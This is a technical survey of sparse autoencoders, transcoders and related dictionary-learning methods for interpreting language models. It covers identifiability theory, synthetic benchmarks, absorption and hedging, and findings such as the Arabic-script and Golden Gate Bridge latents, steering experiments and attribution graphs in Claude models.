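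The residual stream carries features forward, so separate dictionaries for each layer may learn the same feature repeatedly. Cross-layer transcoders are designed to avoid this. Each latent reads the stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Shi and colleagues discuss an example in which a chain of seven latents in successive layers became a single latent. Crosscoders apply the same idea to activations, using latents that reconstruct the residual stream at several layers.

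| Design | What it reads | What it rebuilds or predicts |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | The activation vector at one place | The same vector |
| Transcoder | The input of an MLP layer | The output of that layer |
| Crosscoder | The residual stream at one or more layers | The residual stream at several layers |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The input of an MLP layer | The outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones |

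Designs that cover many layers take a lot of compute to train. Every latent needs a dictionary direction for each layer it writes to, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, and initialized them from single-layer transcoders they had already trained.

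### Designs in use in 2026

The ReLU encoder with an L1 penalty now serves mainly as a baseline. Researchers have not agreed on a successor, but most recent work uses a JumpReLU, TopK or BatchTopK encoder, often with Matryoshka training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) compares the ReLU baseline, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, and BatchTopK with Matryoshka training. Its SAEs have 16,384 or 65,536 latents, and all except the baseline SAEs have a target of 80 or 160 active latents per token.

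Many researchers don't train their own SAEs but download them, so the choices of a few companies matter a lot. Two large collections differ in their designs:

| | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series |
| **Encoder** | JumpReLU, with Matryoshka training | TopK |
| **Active latents per token** | Targets from 10 to 150 | 50 or 100 |
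| **Latents** | About 16,000 to 1 million | About 32,000 to 128,000 |
| **What it decomposes** | Attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, with transcoders for every layer | The residual stream after every layer |

Google DeepMind (2025) released the first in December 2025, and the Qwen team at Alibaba described the second in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The Qwen team added OpenAI's loss term against dead latents, and almost no latents were dead at the end of training. They also discarded extremely long activation vectors, which occurred mostly at the first token of a text, because these would have dominated the squared error.

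Training a collection like this takes a lot of computation. The first Gemma Scope, released in 2024, used more than 20% as much as training GPT-3. McDougall and colleagues write that there is still no consensus on how to measure the quality of an SAE or its latents. They also write that they are less interested in new SAE architectures than in using SAEs on real problems, such as finding out why a model behaves strangely.

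## Whether sparse autoencoders recover features known in advance

We have no list of a language model's features to check an SAE's dictionary against. Researchers instead assume a set of features, then either prove theorems about data made from them or generate such data, train SAEs on it, and count how many of the features the SAEs find. Both approaches usually assume that activation vectors are sparse sums of fixed directions. We have little reason to trust an SAE on a language model if it fails under these conditions, and even if it succeeds, it may still fail on real activations, where features may be arranged differently.

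### When only one dictionary fits

Chen and colleagues count a dictionary as identifiable if every other sparse dictionary that fits the data matches it up to order, scale, splitting and a small error in direction. The definition allows for the first three because we can always list the features in a different order, double a direction and halve its strengths, or split a feature into several latents that each cover part of it.

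They prove that such a dictionary exists under these conditions:

- Each activation vector contains at most s features, and s stays fixed as the number of features, n, grows.
- When a feature is active, its average strength isn't negligible.
- The cosine similarity between any two feature directions is close to zero.
- For any two features, the second is active on far less than 1/√n of the inputs where the first is active.

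The number of features can be unknown, and it can exceed the number of dimensions.

Language models may come close to meeting the first three conditions, since their activation spaces have room for many nearly perpendicular directions. The fourth is much less plausible. With a million features, the limit of 1/√n is 0.1%, and French texts presumably mention Paris more often than that. If one feature implies another, as "dog" implies "animal", then "animal" is active on every input where "dog" is. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic data with 256 features in 48 dimensions, for which 1/√n is about 6%, and the share of features recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached that level.

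Even if only one dictionary fits, training may not find it. Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their training method does find it if the feature directions are random, all features are about equally common, and the SAE is wide enough. If s of the n features are active at once with equal strength, and each latent is active on a fraction p of inputs, the proof requires roughly n(1/p)^s latents. For s = 3 and p = 1%, that is a million latents per feature. In their simulations, three per feature were enough. The proof treats each latent as if it trained alone, whereas in ordinary training, once a latent has learned a feature, that feature is removed from the error used to train the others. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why SAEs of practical width sometimes work.

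Features in language probably also don't meet the requirement of being about equally common. In simulations where half the features were rarer than the other half, the basic method recovered far fewer of the rare features once they occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. A variant that gives groups of latents different target frequencies still recovered many of the rare features when they occurred less than 0.1 times as often.

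### When the recovered strengths are wrong

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic result for a simpler SAE, which has no biases or sparsity penalty and uses the same vectors to encode and decode. They assume that features are independent and that the dot product of two different feature directions is never positive, as when the directions form opposite pairs or triangles. In their solution, the SAE has the correct directions, but when features that share dimensions are active together, it always computes the wrong strengths for them.

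For example, two features might point in opposite directions with strengths 1.0 and 0.8, while a third has its own dimension and a strength of 0.5. The first two nearly cancel, so the SAE's activations for the three features are 0.2, 0 and 0.5, and the weakest feature appears to be the strongest.

Cui and colleagues conclude that an SAE recovers all the features only if they are so sparse that almost no input has two active at once. Language models surely don't meet this condition, since a single token can have a language, a topic and a grammatical role. The assumption about dot products is also restrictive. In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can have no positive dot products with each other, so the theorem covers at most twice as many features as dimensions.

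But the SAE does not cause all of these failures. In the opposite pair, the activation vector contains only the difference between the two strengths, so no method could recover 1.0 and 0.8 from it. The theorem also states that the true dictionary is the only optimal solution in the sparse limit, which can't be right for a plain ReLU without a sparsity penalty. Suppose four features point along the two axes of a plane and their negatives. An SAE with four latents can reconstruct every point in the plane perfectly with these directions or with all four rotated by 45 degrees. A rule that allows only one active latent would exclude the rotated solution.

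As a remedy, Cui and colleagues propose a weighted SAE, whose loss gives less weight to errors in coordinates that mix many features. Researchers don't know which coordinates those are, so the method uses each coordinate's variance as a guide. On synthetic data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, it estimated the features' true strengths more accurately when features were not very sparse. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, it raised an automatic interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points on average. That score measures how well a language model can describe the latents, not whether the SAE has recovered known features. Because the method weights individual coordinates, rotating a residual stream would change the method's results but not what the language model computes.

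### The same dictionary with different codes

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when two SAEs trained on the same data must agree with each other, which is a weaker requirement than matching the true features.

They first prove that two encoders can share a dictionary and still disagree about which features are present. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and up to two latents may be active. One encoder can represent the vector (0.6, 0.8) with the third latent alone, while another uses the first two with activations 0.6 and 0.8. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, but a researcher would conclude that different features were present depending on which encoder they used.

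Their second theorem gives conditions under which the SAEs' dictionaries and codes both nearly agree, up to order and sign. The number of active latents is fixed, and the dictionary can have more directions than the space has dimensions. For any two inputs, the directions active on either one must all be nearly perpendicular to each other, and activations must vary enough. For every latent, there must be pairs of inputs that have only that latent in common. The SAEs' disagreement then shrinks to zero as their reconstruction error does.

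The requirement about pairs of inputs is not met if a latent for "dog" is never active without one for "animal". However, the requirement applies to the SAE's latents rather than the language model's features, so two SAEs could satisfy every condition and still learn the same wrong dictionary.

Nelson and colleagues tested this on 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. When they trained two ordinary TopK SAEs, their matched directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.61. The researchers then allowed negative activations, added a penalty on overlap between active directions, and let the encoder refine its code in five steps. The similarity rose to 0.999, and the two SAEs used almost exactly the same latents on each input. Part of the improvement reflects the data, where a feature's strength could be negative. An ordinary TopK SAE needs two latents to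 represent such a feature, but the ones tested had only one latent per feature.

On Pythia-160M, the SAEs with the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but agreed with each other slightly less than ordinary TopK SAEs did. They still missed about 15% of the squared length of the activation vectors, so we may not be able to infer much about them from the theorem's guarantee for small errors.

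### Counting recovered features

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge ran early recovery experiments in 2022. For each true feature, they found the latent with the most similar dictionary direction and recorded the cosine similarity, a measure researchers still use. According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), such early tests typically used only about twice as many latents as dimensions, whereas SAEs for language models often use at least 32 times as many.

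Korznikov and colleagues built data from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each sparse autoencoder (SAE) 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, matching the data. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

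In a second test, the rarest feature appeared in about one input in 300,000 and the most common in one in 16. Each of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

This is a severe test. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the typical false signal when reading another feature is about √(20/100), or 0.45, compared with 0.11 for 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions. Language models probably have less interference. TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other three designs failed for a reason other than missing information. Explained variance alone would not have revealed the failure.

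In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to make synthetic data more like language. Their benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. The most common features are active on up to 40% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.05%. Two thirds of the features are arranged in trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together. The benchmark also adds correlations between features.

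The researchers trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has latents. At least three quarters of the features therefore had no latent of their own. They matched each latent to the feature with the most similar direction and calculated F1, which is high only if the latent is rarely active without its feature (high precision) and rarely inactive when the feature is present (high recall). The best design, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Supervised probes, trained with the correct labels for the 4,096 most common features, reached 0.974. Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision, and no setting brought both close to perfect.

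Chanin and Garriga-Alonso rank the designs differently from Korznikov and colleagues, who found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost nothing and that only plain TopK did well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK. A result on one synthetic dataset may therefore not be enough to choose a design for a language model.

Bricken and colleagues worried that an encoder could be too strong, and the benchmark also tests this. A matching pursuit SAE chooses latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. It gave the best reconstructions in the benchmark but poor latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions to increase the overlap between features, its explained variance rose while its recovery of the true features fell. It had apparently learned to exploit accidental overlaps between directions. The five-step encoder of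 Nelson and colleagues did much better on synthetic data, but it had one latent for every feature and the features formed no trees. A stronger encoder may help only if the dictionary has enough latents for all the features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the problem lies in the SAEs and their training, because the features in their synthetic data are linear. That is right for the benchmark, but on a language model SAEs could have these problems and also face features that are not linear. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly those features are correlated, so they had to guess these settings. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same synthetic data to check whether scores designed for language models rise when SAEs recover the true features better.

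### Matched latents that stay inactive

A latent can have the right dictionary direction and still be useless for detecting its feature, because the decoder sets the direction while the encoder determines when the latent is active. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (July 2026) tested for this with a toy model like those of Elhage and colleagues. The model compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and retained only 22 of the features after training.

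Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed vectors and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. With 4 latents active per input, the SAEs recovered all 22 features in each of three runs. With 13 active, they recovered 11% on average, although their reconstruction error was about 34 times lower. Each input had about one active feature on average, so 13 active latents were far too many.

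For each feature, Bal then switched the matched latent off on inputs that contained only that feature, and forced it on when the feature was absent. With the better SAE, switching off the matched latent typically changed the intended output about 169 times as much as the average other output. But for 2 of the 22 features, the matched latent was never active when the feature was present, so switching it off did nothing. Both matches had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.999.

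Each of these two features belonged to a pair with opposite directions, and the SAE had learned only one latent for each pair. The latent's direction matches both features in the pair if the sign is ignored, but its activation can't be negative, so it detects only one of them. Forcing the activation to a negative value still increased the other feature in the output, so a researcher could use the latent to change a feature that it can't detect. With a signed cosine similarity, like the one Korznikov and colleagues use, these two features would have counted as having no matching latent.

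The paper's abstract wrongly states that up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold in the worse SAE had inactive latents. The 77% is 17 of all 22 matched pairs, and only one of those 17 passed the threshold. In a later run with stricter control of randomness, 18 features passed and 3 of them had inactive latents. Bal attributes the changed counts to different weights after training, but the recovery rate rose from 11% to 82%, a change so large that the figures for this SAE seem unreliable. The result for the better SAE was 2 of 22 in both runs.

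Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts defined by handwritten prompts. Only 7 passed a looser threshold of 0.5, which is too few to estimate a rate, and one of those 7 had a latent that was never active when the concept was present.

### Absorption

Absorption, in which a general latent stays off where a more specific one is active, also makes latents miss their features. To see why it happens, suppose a language model has two features for spelling tasks, "starts with S" and "is the word *short*", with perpendicular directions s and t of length 1. If both features have strength 1 when active, the activation vector is s for "sun" and s + t for "short".

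The dictionary we want has one latent along s and one along t. A second dictionary keeps the latent along s but replaces the other with a latent along s + t, rescaled to length 1. The first latent reads along s − t, which gives 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". The second reads along t and has an activation of 1.41 for "short". Both dictionaries rebuild both vectors exactly, but they have different costs:

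| Word | Separate latents | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "sun" | 1 active, total activation 1 | 1 active, total activation 1 |
| "short" | 2 active, total activation 2 | 1 active, total activation 1.41 |

Absorption therefore lowers the sparsity penalty, whether that penalty is on the number of active latents or the sum of their activations. It works because "short" always starts with S. If the second feature could also occur without the first, a latent along s + t would wrongly add s in those cases, and the SAE would need a third latent to avoid the error.

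In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, so there was no superposition. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When one feature could occur only together with the most common feature, the latent for the most common feature turned off whenever the other feature was present.

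They then looked for absorption in language models using first letters, since the correct answer for every word is known. In one Gemma Scope SAE, a latent for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81 but was inactive on "short", where a latent for that specific word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe found for the letter S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as large. Switching it off strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but had little effect after they removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe's. The "short" latent was therefore also encoding that the word starts with S.

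Chanin and colleagues measured the rate of absorption among words whose first letter a linear probe identified correctly. They counted a word as absorbed if all the main latents for its letter were inactive and one other latent, pointing at least slightly along the probe's direction, affected the model's answer much more than any other latent did. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched the probe at identifying first letters.

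These rates are probably too low, because the measure misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent is only weakly active. The measure also doesn't work in the last layers of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has already copied the letter to another token. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a finer measure of how much of the signal along the probe's direction comes from latents other than the main ones. Most of this evidence concerns spelling, and absorption may be more or less common for the features that researchers care about most.

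Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which several latents divide a feature in a way that people can understand. For example, one Gemma Scope SAE had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l, which a researcher can easily combine. In absorption, a latent fails to activate on some inputs that have the feature, and these exceptions are hard to guess from the inputs on which it does activate.

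### Hedging

Correlated features cause another error when an SAE has too few latents. Suppose French text and mentions of Paris have perpendicular directions a and b, each with strength 1, and the SAE has only one latent. Its activation is 1 on French text and 0 on everything else. If 30% of French texts mention Paris and 5% of other texts do, the average activation vector is

a + 0.3b for French text, and 0.05b for other text.

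The SAE rebuilds other text as its constant offset, and French text as the offset plus the latent's direction. The squared error is lowest when both reconstructions equal these averages, so the offset is 0.05b and the latent's direction is

(a + 0.3b) − 0.05b = a + 0.25b.

The latent is active on exactly the right texts, but it now points partly towards Paris. If mentions of Paris were equally common in both groups, b would cancel and the direction would be correct. If they were rarer in French text, the latent would point slightly away from Paris. Adding a second latent for Paris would fix this, because using the first to predict Paris would no longer improve the reconstruction.

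Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this hedging and find it in both toy models and SAEs for language models. It gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. They think that SAEs for language models almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features, and that those features are almost certainly correlated, so hedging should affect every such SAE. They suspect that it is a main reason why SAEs do worse than supervised methods. *SynthSAEBench* gives some support for the mechanism. Stronger correlations increased explained variance but slightly lowered F1, as we would expect if latents mixed correlated features to improve reconstruction.

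### Repairs and their costs

The sparsity penalty causes absorption, while the reconstruction error causes hedging. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption, because more specific latents are available to absorb the general ones. Narrowing it does the reverse. Allowing more active latents reduces absorption, but in the first-letter tests it also made latents respond to more of the wrong words. Chanin and colleagues therefore doubt that adjusting size and sparsity can solve the problem.

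Matryoshka training, which targets absorption, gave the best match to the true features in *SynthSAEBench*, but its reconstruction was worse. It also left many latents dead when few could be active at once, and an additional loss term only partly fixed this. The first part of the dictionary is especially prone to hedging because it is narrow. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso propose modifying Matryoshka training to address this.

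Other designs change the units. *Tree SAE* (2026) builds a hierarchy of features into the SAE, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* replaces single directions with subspaces. Both use the first-letter test to measure absorption. A hierarchy should help where one feature always implies another, but it doesn't by itself prevent hedging between features that are only correlated, such as French and Paris.

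## What sparse autoencoders have found in language models

To evaluate an SAE on a real language model, researchers look at what activates a latent and whether changing that latent alters the output in a corresponding way, since they can't count recovered features. They also measure how well the model still works when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. Most of the evidence in favor of SAEs comes from studies of this kind from 2023 to 2025.

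### One latent in a one-layer transformer

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues published the most detailed study of individual latents. They decomposed the 512 neurons in the only MLP layer of a small transformer, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. One of the 4,096 latents in their main SAE responds to Arabic script, which Persian and Urdu also use.

Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. That share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. The latent misses some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), on which a different Arabic latent is active. Over 40 million tokens, its activation correlated at 0.74 with a simple test for Arabic script.

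The researchers then estimated the latent's effect on the output, which is easy in a one-layer model because the layer's output goes almost directly into the scores for the next token. Multiplying the latent's dictionary direction by the matrices that follow shows which tokens it makes more likely. Most tokens had values near zero, but a small, separate group of Arabic characters and fragments of them had high values. When the researchers subtracted the latent's contribution from the activations on Arabic text, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters and slightly better at predicting punctuation that other scripts share. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value, the model generated text that fitted their interpretation of the latent. SAE training does not use the model's output, so these effects are independent evidence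 that the model uses the latent.

No single neuron responds to Arabic script the way the latent does. The researchers checked the 20 inputs that most strongly activated each neuron and found Arabic script in only one input, for one neuron. The latent's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. The neuron whose activations correlate best with the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. A text is rarely in two languages at once, so languages can share neurons with little interference.

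Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer from a different random seed. Its SAE had a latent for Arabic script whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the matching latent from the first transformer. The latent is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But both transformers learned from the same data, and the toy models suggest that two networks can arrive at the same mixture of features.

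### Ratings of latents and neurons

The researchers chose the Arabic latent because a computer can recognise the script, which made it an easy case. To assess typical latents, one researcher rated 412 ranges of activation from a random sample of 162 latents and neurons, without knowing which were which. The ranges included weak activations because many neurons appear to have a single meaning when judged only by their strongest activations. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. The researchers considered a latent with a score above 8 quite interpretable, while a score of 0 meant that the rater could not even guess what a neuron represented.

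"Towards Monosemanticity" also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to test whether latents were easier to interpret than neurons. Claude read examples of text that activated a latent or neuron and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to predict activations on new text, and its predictions were significantly better for latents. In another version, Claude used the explanation to judge whether the latent or neuron made a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

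These comparisons left out 460 of the 4,096 latents, which were either dead or active on fewer than one token in a million. The comparisons also covered the neurons of only one small model, and in 2026 researchers reported much better results for neurons in larger models.

As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the shuffled network. Many of the SAE's latents each responded to a single token, such as "file" or a full stop. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar kinds of text, such as computer code, and the researchers could not interpret them. Because an SAE can find single-token latents even in a shuffled network, such a latent is little evidence that the transformer has learned anything. The Arabic latent is better evidence because the trained network also uses it to make appropriate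 predictions.

### Comparison with other directions

In the same year, Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE latents in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, with the stream's coordinates, random directions, and directions found by PCA and ICA. GPT-4 described 150 directions of each kind, and GPT-3.5 used each description to predict the direction's activations on other text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

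In early layers, SAE latents scored much higher than any of the alternatives. ICA was the best of the others, which makes sense because it also looks for directions with rare, large values. The advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4, ICA did about as well as the SAE, and in the last layer the SAE was hardly better than the alternatives. The researchers suggest that SAEs may work less well there, or that later latents are harder to describe from their inputs because they mainly influence the output.

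Individual scores also varied widely. Among the first five latents in one dictionary, the lowest score was −0.11, for a latent described as responding to actions, and the highest was 0.57, for one described as responding mainly to the number 5.

Even when an SAE had fewer latents than the residual stream had dimensions, its latents were about as interpretable as those of an overcomplete SAE, although it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Interpretable latents are therefore not enough to show that a model uses superposition. On MLP activations, the SAEs found many latents that were more interpretable than neurons, but so many latents were dead that the live ones often did not outnumber the neurons.

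### Changing the answer to a grammatical task

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether a few latents could account for a specific behaviour. They used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran a larger model, Pythia-410M, on this sentence and on a version with another name, such as "Vanessa", in place of "Bob". They then transferred some latents' activations from the second run to the first. If latent j has direction d_j and activation f_j on the original sentence and g_j on the changed one, the new activation vector is

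x′ = x + Σ_j (g_j − f_j) d_j,

where the sum covers only the chosen latents. An automatic search over 50 examples decided which latents to transfer first. The researchers measured how close the model's predictions came to its predictions for the changed sentence.

To get as close to the target predictions with PCA directions as with SAE latents, the researchers had to transfer more directions and change the activation vector more. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage over PCA, so the benefit came from sparsity and not just from training an autoencoder. But the sparser dictionaries could not get as close to the target predictions, even when the researchers transferred many latents, because they reconstructed the activations less accurately and lost some of the information the model used to choose the name.

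### Millions of latents

These models were tiny even for 2023, and it was unclear whether SAEs would work on a model in commercial use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs to decompose the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents.

Training such an SAE takes a lot of computation, so Templeton and colleagues first trained many smaller ones to find the best way to use a given amount. The lowest training loss they could reach fell roughly as a power of the computation, and the best numbers of latents and training steps rose as powers of it. They used these trends to set the length of the largest run. The training loss measures only reconstruction and sparsity. They found that a lower loss usually came with more interpretable latents,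 but they had little confidence that it was the best measure.

The most famous latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all its strongest activations are on references to the bridge, while some weaker ones are on references to other bridges and tourist attractions. It also responds to descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and to pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. For this and three other latents, Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 activating texts matched the researchers' description of the latent. The match was good for strong activations and worse for weak ones. The researchers found it harder to measure how often a latent failed to activate on text that fitted its description, the error that absorption causes.

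Another latent responds to several kinds of mistakes in computer code. It was active when programs in three languages misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt", but not when the same misspelling occurred in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions.

Most of the latents were not copies of individual neurons. The researchers compared a random subset of latents from the smallest SAE with every neuron in the earlier layers, and for 82% of these latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. In a comparison of 100 latents with 100 neurons, the latents were also more interpretable on average.

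### Steering

Templeton and colleagues tested what these latents do by setting them to chosen values while the model was running, a method called steering. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest normal activation, the model described itself as the bridge.

The latent for code errors gave more informative results:

| Code in the prompt | Setting of the latent | What the model did |
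|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 times its maximum | Produced an error message |
| Contains a misspelled variable | −5 times its maximum | Gave the output that the corrected code would have produced |
| The same, with a prompt for another line of code | −5 times its maximum | Rewrote the code without the mistake |

Another latent is active on functions that add numbers, including functions that only call another function that adds. When the researchers held it at five times its maximum activation while the model processed a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model output 3 and an explanation that the function returns a sum.

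These results are hard to explain if the latents merely correlate with certain words, because the interventions changed the model's behaviour as the descriptions predicted, on prompts where the latents would normally have been inactive. However, steering can set a latent's activation to a negative value or to ten times its normal maximum. Neither occurs in normal use, so strong steering may produce effects that the latent does not ordinarily have.

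Steering also can't establish whether a latent is one of the network's own units. Suppose a network represents French text along direction a and mentions of Paris along direction b, and an SAE has a latent along a + b for French texts about Paris. The latent has a clear description, and adding its direction to the activations should make the model write about Paris in French, so it would pass both tests even though the network represents the two properties separately. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a model is really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

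### How much remains unexplained

An SAE with many interpretable latents may still miss much of what the model does. To measure this, researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model's predictions become. How serious the decline seems depends heavily on what they compare it with.

Bricken and colleagues measured how much the loss increased when they replaced the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction, and compared this with the increase from setting all the activations to zero. With their main SAE, the first increase was 21% of the second, so they counted 79% of the layer's contribution as recovered. Their largest SAE, which had 32 times as many latents, recovered 94.5%. They warned that the last few per cent may require a very large number of rare features. Cunningham and colleagues instead reported perplexity, which rose from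 25 to 40 when they replaced the residual stream after layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, showed how much the two kinds of measure can differ. They trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the model. It recovered 98.2% by the first measure. But the baseline for that measure is setting the residual stream to zero, which ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. They therefore also estimated how much compute it would take to train a language model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction, and found that it was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

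Wider SAEs reduce this gap, but only slowly. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction error of SAEs with n latents, of which k are active at a time:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

An error of 1 corresponds to always predicting the average activation vector. The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider, but the second does not depend on n at all. The formula gives these errors:

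| Active latents | 1 million latents | 16 million latents | Unlimited latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 36% | 30% | 20% |
| 128 | 28% | 23% | 18% |

With 32 active latents, making the SAE 16 times as wide reduces the error by only 6 percentage points, and about a fifth of the variance would remain unexplained at any width. The last column extrapolates far beyond any SAE that the researchers trained. But adding the constant term made the formula fit substantially better, and the researchers suggest that the activations may contain noise or structure that a sparse sum of directions does not capture. They also found that larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same error.

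Wider SAEs also have practical problems. In the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, 2% of the latents were dead at 1 million, 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million. The largest SAE therefore had about 12 million working latents, less than five times as many as the 4-million-latent SAE, despite being more than eight times as wide. All three SAEs left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is in text, the wider an SAE must be to have a latent for it, and they describe their set of latents as incomplete.

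Gao and colleagues avoided most dead latents with the loss term described earlier, but many of the texts that activated the latents for GPT-4 did not fit a single meaning. They also found a weakness in automated scores like those Cunningham and colleagues used. One latent was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still got a high score. An explanation scores well if it covers the cases where a latent is active, and its score drops little if it also covers many where the latent is inactive. The problem gets worse in wide SAEs, whose latents tend to be more specific.

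"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" measured how widely removing a latent from GPT-2 small affects the scores for upcoming tokens. Removing one latent affected the equivalent of 10% to 14% of the scores, compared with 60% for removing one coordinate of the residual stream. Latents are therefore more selective than coordinates both in what they affect and in what activates them.

### Latents as steps in a computation

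Most of these studies looked at latents one at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used latents to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, arrives at particular answers. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents to stand in for all the model's MLP layers.

For each prompt, they build a version of the model with latents in place of neurons. They copy the attention patterns from the original model and add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction is wrong, so that the new version matches the original on that prompt. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one latent on another is easy to calculate. They draw the active latents as points in a graph and the effects as arrows, and remove everything that contributes little to the answer. Finally, they manually group latents with similar meanings.

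One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for naming a capital to activate latents for saying "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

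The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model by pushing groups of latents to negative values. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the group for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the group for naming a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with the California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

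This is better evidence than steering with a single latent, because the researchers predicted how one group would affect another and what the model would answer. But some of the effects in earlier layers are bound to agree with the graph, because the method holds the activations there at chosen values. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

The researchers also found signs of planning in rhyming poems. Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model started a line that had to rhyme with "grab it". Suppressing these latents and activating one for "green" changed the probability of the last word, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. They found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

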